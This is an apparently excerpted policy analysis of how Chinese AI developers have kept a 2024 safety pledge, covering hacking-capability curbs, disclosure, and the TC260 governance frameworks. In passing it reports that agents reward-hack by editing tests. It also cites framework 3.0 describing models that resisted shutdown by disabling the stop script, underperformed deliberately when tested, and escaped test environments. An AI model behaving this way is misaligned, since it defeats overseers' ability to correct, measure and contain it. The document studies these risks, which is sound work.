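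K3 was therefore well behind the leaders, though ahead of GLM-5.2. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to carry out attacks. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models, so the scores compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. K3 took only some of the tests because of the way it was hosted, which makes the estimate of its overall ability less certain.

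After releasing K3's weights, Moonshot took a different approach to its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from its training text and practice environments while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

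This method suits open-weight models, because users can't undo it as easily as they can remove refusals. The effect was modest, though, and no outsider has verified it. Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability, but K3.1 Pro still scored higher than its predecessor.

Moonshot also said that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This comes close to a risk threshold, but the limit rises whenever another company builds a better hacking model, and it may rise quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Moonshot only stays behind the frontier, defenders may have just a few months to prepare before anyone can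 download a model with similar abilities.

Among the signatories, Zhipu has given the clearest account of protecting an open release. It said it had trained or equipped GLM-5.3 to reject malicious requests while still helping with legitimate defensive tests. Anyone with the weights could try to remove these protections, so the two-week delay was probably more useful for giving security partners a head start. Zhipu also released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under an MIT licence, which doesn't forbid harmful use, although forbidding it is one of the easiest measures that might satisfy the pledge.

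### What companies disclose

Zhipu's record varies by model. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about the model. The 2024 pledge requires companies to explain their safety measures and their models' limits, though not to publish a framework. With GLM-5.3, Zhipu reported a specific danger, published hacking scores and explained how it would respond, which is much closer to what commitment V describes.

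GLM-5.3 Flash is a less encouraging case. Before Zhipu confirmed that it had made the model, people used it under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers. They didn't know who the developer was, so they couldn't look up its account of the model's risks. Zhipu could argue that an anonymous trial isn't a release, and the pledge doesn't settle whether it counts as one.

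Moonshot, which made none of these commitments, has published a technical report on K3 and a before-and-after figure for its safeguards on K3.1 Pro. The figure is useful because it gives other researchers a specific claim to test.

### Research on agents

DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might change the tests so that the faulty program passes. In October 2026, Concordia AI described how DeepSeek mitigates this behaviour in agents.

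This work fits commitment VI well, under which companies study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and share what they find. An agent that cheats in training may also learn to get around human instructions in other settings. But DeepSeek would have reason to do this work without a pledge, because customers don't want an agent that only pretends to fix their software.

Zhipu also helped write the November 2026 recommendations on open-weight models. But Graylin and colleagues found that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese labs' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Commitment VI is easy to meet, since one useful paper would arguably be enough. DeepSeek and Zhipu seem to have met it, and there is little basis for judging most of the others.

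### How well have companies abroad kept their promises?

Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments is the best comparison. They asked 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers, and answered them from evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024.

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest (OpenAI) | 83% |
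| Lowest (Apple) | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had less than six months to produce evidence before the cut-off.

The 53% average may understate how well the companies kept their promises, because missing evidence counted as a zero even though seven of the eight commitments didn't require companies to publish anything.

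No similar score exists for the Chinese signatories. They would probably score poorly under the same method, because DeepSeek and others have published little about their safety tests.

Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments were often vague and applied the same promises to companies with very different businesses. The Chinese pledge has these problems too, but it did better on public reporting. The White House commitments had no mechanism for monitoring what companies did, and Wang and colleagues suggest asking companies for a public report after six months. CAICT published its signatories' practices about seven months after the pledge, which was good timing, but the reports needed far more detail.

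Chinese developers did worse than the signatories as a whole at keeping the Seoul promise to publish a framework. None of the three Chinese signatories was on METR's December 2025 list, but five signatories from other countries were also missing.

### What changed because of the pledge?

The pledge led directly to the website where CAICT publishes summaries of companies' practices, and to whatever work the companies did to prepare those summaries. Its influence on the models is much harder to find.

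Timing is one reason to doubt that the pledge was the main cause of these changes. Zhipu's delay, ByteDance's department and Moonshot's curbs all came at least 19 months after the pledge, within about three months of one another. If the pledge had been the main cause, at least some visible changes should have come in 2025. The sharp improvement in models' hacking ability explains the timing better, as does the publicity after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

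Similarly, signing the pledge doesn't seem to have made Zhipu act very differently from Moonshot, which didn't sign. Outside testers found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 would both go along with offensive hacking tasks, and both companies took new precautions a few months later. A comparison of two companies can't prove much, especially as Zhipu had also joined the Seoul Commitments.

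The government may also have influenced Moonshot's decision. In October 2026, shortly before Moonshot announced its curbs, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find security flaws. Moonshot had reason to want a model less likely to fall under such rules. But it must have chosen its training data before the draft rules came out, so they can't be the whole explanation unless Moonshot knew they were coming.

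Official pressure is less evident in Zhipu's delay. Lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues in July that the government hadn't pushed them to keep their weights private. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* also concludes that officials didn't see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Zhipu may have judged on its own that GLM-5.3 was different.

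Companies also have commercial reasons to take safety more seriously. Graylin and colleagues report that a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from abroad, where customers and regulators may ask harder questions. Seed's staff reportedly believe that large-scale use of models will depend on safety and alignment. On that view, ByteDance would have needed its new department even if no subsidiary had signed a pledge.

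The pledge could still have helped in ways that outsiders can't see. A safety researcher at Alibaba or Tencent might have used it to get more staff or another week of testing. An internal record from early 2025 that cited the pledge as the reason for such a decision would be good evidence of influence, but no signatory is known to have published one.

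## Why did the companies sign, and do such pledges become binding rules?

The industry ministry's wishes best explain who signed the 2024 pledge and what the signatories did next, though other motives probably played a part. No binding Chinese rule is known to have resulted from the pledge so far. New rules seem more likely to come from the work of TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, which published its first AI safety framework three months before the companies signed.

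The signatories have said little publicly about why they signed. Observers can still compare five explanations, because each predicts different signatories and different behaviour afterwards.

### Five explanations for signing

In January 2025, Singer described a "surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. If companies signed because they worried about dangerous models, one would expect them to have named the dangers and taken precautions unprompted. Few visibly did so in the first year, and Moonshot AI and Baichuan did not sign at all, although their chief executives had spoken about extreme risks. Zhipu's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 is more consistent with such worry. But Tang Jie, a Zhipu founder, has suggested that safety may remain a low-level problem until models reach true artificial general intelligence, according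 to OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* (2026).

Companies behaved much as they would if they mainly wanted to please the ministry. In that case, those that depend on it most would sign readily, answer CAICT's requests and do nothing more. Two state-owned telecoms groups were involved from the start, one through a subsidiary, and the five later signatories sell phones, telecoms equipment or cybersecurity products. Eighteen companies described their practices when CAICT asked, mostly in general terms. However, Moonshot AI and StepFun stayed off the list without any known penalty, so either the pressure was mild or CAICT never asked them.

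Companies may also have signed to prepare for regulation. If so, we would expect them to have tried to influence the rules as well as comply with them. Some signatories have had the chance to do so. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of TC260's second framework. This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one, since a company that helps to write standards may want both the ministry's goodwill and acceptable rules. If companies did sign to prepare for regulation, we would also expect binding rules on the same subjects to follow, which has happened only in part.

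Companies that wanted a better reputation abroad should have given foreign customers and governments something to check, but they have done little of this. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against American designations that they consider unjustified, according to Graylin and colleagues. A published safety framework would be an easy way to support that effort, but neither company is known to have one, and neither has joined the Seoul Commitments. The motive may be getting stronger as labs, which earn little from text-based AI at home, rely more on customers abroad.

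The fifth explanation, China's wish for a voice in AI diplomacy, applies more to the organisers than to the companies. According to Singer, China starts its own projects before joining international ones because an idea needs Chinese roots to keep its legitimacy at home. If this explanation is right, the organisers would have presented the pledge to foreigners and used it in negotiations. They presented it to foreigners in 2025, with a bilingual text, a launch at an international conference and a new commitment on cooperation.

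There is less evidence that the pledge serves China's diplomacy. When foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked on 15 September 2026 about American researchers' warnings on AI, he pointed to the TC260 framework released the day before, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The article does not report any mention of the companies' pledge. China's largest diplomatic project of the year was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in July. It focuses on training and access to computing power for developing countries, so a promise by Alibaba to red-team its models is of little direct use to it.

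The ministry's influence explains more of this record than any of the other four motives. Diplomacy helps explain why the 2025 revision looks the way it does but gives an individual company little reason to sign.

### Safety as compliance, and the argument about chips

At the 2026 World AI Conference, Graylin and colleagues found for the Asia Society, an American organisation, that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance, which fits this reading. Contacts close to the regulators also told them that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. A company with this attitude has good reason to sign a pledge presented by a ministry's think tank, but little reason to do more until a rule requires it.

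Paul Triolo, who contributed to the same report, is more optimistic. He saw a "major evolution in thinking" since the previous year's conference and praised Shanghai AI Laboratory for treating safety as an engineering problem. The two views are compatible because Triolo was mainly describing research institutes, while the finding on compliance is about developers. He also notes that there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. The institutes may therefore learn a lot about testing without changing what the companies do.

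Several people Graylin spoke to partly blamed American chip restrictions for the problem. They argued that a lab short of computing power is more likely to skimp on testing, and that Washington would supply more chips if it really cared about safety. The labs do lack computing power, and they lose engineering time adapting their models to Huawei's AI chips, which practitioners described as roughly two generations behind the leading international ones.

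The argument is plausible for some kinds of safety work. Testing whether retraining a model removes its refusals, for example, requires chips that could otherwise serve customers. But publishing a risk threshold or a description of past tests takes almost no computing power, and most signatories have not done that either. Developers might also use extra chips to train a larger model instead of running better tests.

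The people making the argument also had an interest in it, since the request Graylin heard most often was for removal from American sanctions and export-control lists. The report does not show that Chinese labs with more chips test more thoroughly, which would be better evidence. Moonshot AI has allegedly used advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and it later curbed its model's hacking ability, but one company does not establish a pattern.

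### Did the pledge of 2019–2020 lead to law?

Singer's claim that AIIA's involvement tends to foreshadow regulation rests on one earlier episode. He writes that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and created an industry self-discipline pledge. He says the recommendations became the basis for China's rules on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, which choose the next video or product a user sees. The government issued the algorithm rules in 2021 and the deepfake rules in 2022, and both are binding.

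The dates fit, and CAICT's officials were in a position to pass on what they had learned. But Singer does not identify a requirement in either regulation that came from the pledge, or an official who relied on it. He also credits the working groups' recommendations, which regulators could have used even if no company had signed the pledge.

Other work from Singer's institution, the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that the rules had a different main purpose. Its 2023 research found that information control was a central goal of both regulations, and traced their contents to Chinese academics, bureaucrats and journalists. Sheehan and Singer later wrote that control over politically sensitive content had been the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules, while privacy, discrimination and effects on workers were secondary concerns.

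The Communist Party did not need an industry alliance to give it that goal. The Cyberspace Administration, which led the work on both regulations, is also separate from the ministry behind AIIA, although that ministry co-issued them. AIIA's experts may well have contributed technical ideas, but the government would probably have regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes without them. The pledge came before the regulations, but it is unclear whether it influenced them.

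A drafting history could establish whether the pledge influenced the regulations. An unusual requirement could also establish this if it appeared in the pledge before anyone else had proposed it and later appeared in the regulations.

The earlier rules followed the pledge within about three years. On the same timetable, a regulation based on the December 2024 commitments could still be issued in 2027, so the lack of one in 2026 does not prove Singer wrong.

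### The TC260 frameworks

TC260, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law, and argues that the annual updates let the regulator keep its influence without issuing new laws.

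| Document | Binding? | Relation to the 2024 pledge | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | No | Came first; both cover data quality and disclosure | Weapons, self-replicating AI, registration of powerful systems |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | No | Covers the same subjects in more detail | Misuse of open models, circuit breakers, risk grades |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No, though regulators reportedly consult it | Takes up agents and robots, as in commitment VI | Safeguards that users can remove, AI that improves itself, models that deceive testers |
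| Agent identity guide, 2026 | No | Takes up agents | A way to identify each agent |
| Agent safety standard, in drafting | Yes, once in force | Takes up agents | Legal force |
| Expert draft AI laws | No | Came first | Provisions on frontier safety |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists the risk of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. TC260 also warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommended keeping sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets, and registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold.

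The organisers of the pledge may have taken the phrase "uncontrollable elements" from this text, or at least the same discussions, but they left out the weapons and the threshold.

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 warned that flaws in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. Its response was weak, calling only for better assessment of how flaws spread. It made more specific proposals on loss of control, calling for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations.

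TC260 published this framework in September 2025, less than two months after the revised company commitments had dropped "uncontrollable elements". China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, saw the framework as a "major leap" from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Circuit breakers then appeared in the companies' agent convention of November 2026. In this case the idea entered a state-guided document a year before it entered a pledge, the reverse of the order Singer describes.

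Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for a domestic audience, partly because it released the document at China's annual cybersecurity week and not at the United Nations meetings a week later. Version 2.0 does have an official English translation, and TC260 linked the first version to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which could suggest a foreign audience. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the frameworks are a better guide to future Chinese rules than they would be if they had been written for diplomacy.

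TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework on 14 September 2026. The Cyberspace Administration guided the work, and research institutes and companies took part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

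They also describe some models that refused to shut down and disabled the script meant to stop them. Others deliberately performed badly when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. A signatory that had kept its original promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents would have been looking for this behaviour.

TC260 acknowledges that people may disable the safeguards on open models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also believes that outsiders struggle to audit closed models' rules, because one company designs them by itself. The 2024 pledge addresses these problems only with the word "appropriate".

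### How a framework becomes a rule

Version 3.0 has no legal force and no deadline, but OhmyNews reports that the Cyberspace Administration uses it to classify risks in security assessments and as a reference when companies register AI services. An agent that can operate other software would then face a stricter review than a chatbot that only writes text. The source is a South Korean commentary, not the regulator, but if it is accurate, the framework could affect companies without any new law.

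Standards are another, more formal route to binding rules. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Concordia AI noted that national plans for AI standards explicitly mentioned frontier risks. By October 2025, standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect. They cannot have come from the companies' pledge, which does not mention labels. They may not have come from the framework either, because the 2022 deepfake rules already required some labels.

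Work on risk grades began even faster. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn its grading system into a formal standard. The system grades AI products by how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely they are used. It could give regulators a reason to treat a powerful model more strictly. Under the pledge, stricter treatment depends on each company's own "risk baselines".

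Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told the state media outlet CNR that industry bodies could bring users and security companies together to write group standards, which might then become industry or national standards (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same report, a researcher involved in governance described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. CAICT's pledge so far includes only companies' own assessments.

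CAICT could use this route itself, since it is already leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk. But Chinese industry standards are voluntary, so turning the six commitments into such a standard would make them more precise without making them compulsory.

### Agents are the nearest case

The 2024 promise closest to becoming a binding rule concerns agents. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), the appendix on agents in version 3.0 recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person approve its high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running.

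China has also issued a guide on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026. The "Z" marks it as guidance, so companies need not follow it. By September 2026, China had begun drafting a national standard on agent safety. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that this standard will be mandatory and quotes Brian Tse of Concordia AI as saying it would be the first of its kind in the world.

If the standard requires developers to test whether an agent obeys an order to stop, a company that had studied the problem under commitment VI would be better prepared, and its results might help the drafters choose a test. This would be a modest version of what Singer predicted. But the government's joint policy on agents in May 2026, which warned of "operational loss of control", is a more direct source for the standard than a clause the companies' organisers had removed a year earlier. The companies' own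 agent convention cannot have prompted the standard, because it came in November, after the drafting had begun.

### The draft AI laws

A comprehensive AI law could make several of the commitments binding at once. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and two groups of scholars soon began writing their own versions. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led one group, and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led the other. Both drafts contain several provisions relevant to frontier safety, according to the talk *AI Policy in China*. Neither draft has legal force. Both groups started before the companies signed the pledge in December 2024, so they did not take the idea of regulating frontier AI from it.

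Expert drafts were still under discussion in October 2026, when Concordia AI covered them in its newsletter, and the government had promised in May to speed up its own work. But Zhang has argued that China needs more than a single statute. She recommends adapting the whole legal system, for example by adding AI rules to the road traffic law when legislators revise it, in essays summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

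Even binding rules may require little of developers. China's revised Cybersecurity Law is binding and now has a clause on AI, but the clause sets general aims for the state and does not require companies to red-team models or withhold them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* interprets the clause as a signal of continued policy attention.

If legislators follow Zhang's approach, they could make parts of the pledge compulsory one at a time. A standard might require red-teaming for agents, while the promise to take "appropriate" measures for open-weight models stayed voluntary. It would then be hard to tell whether the pledge had become law, since officials could have based each requirement on TC260's frameworks, foreign rules or an incident that alarmed them instead.
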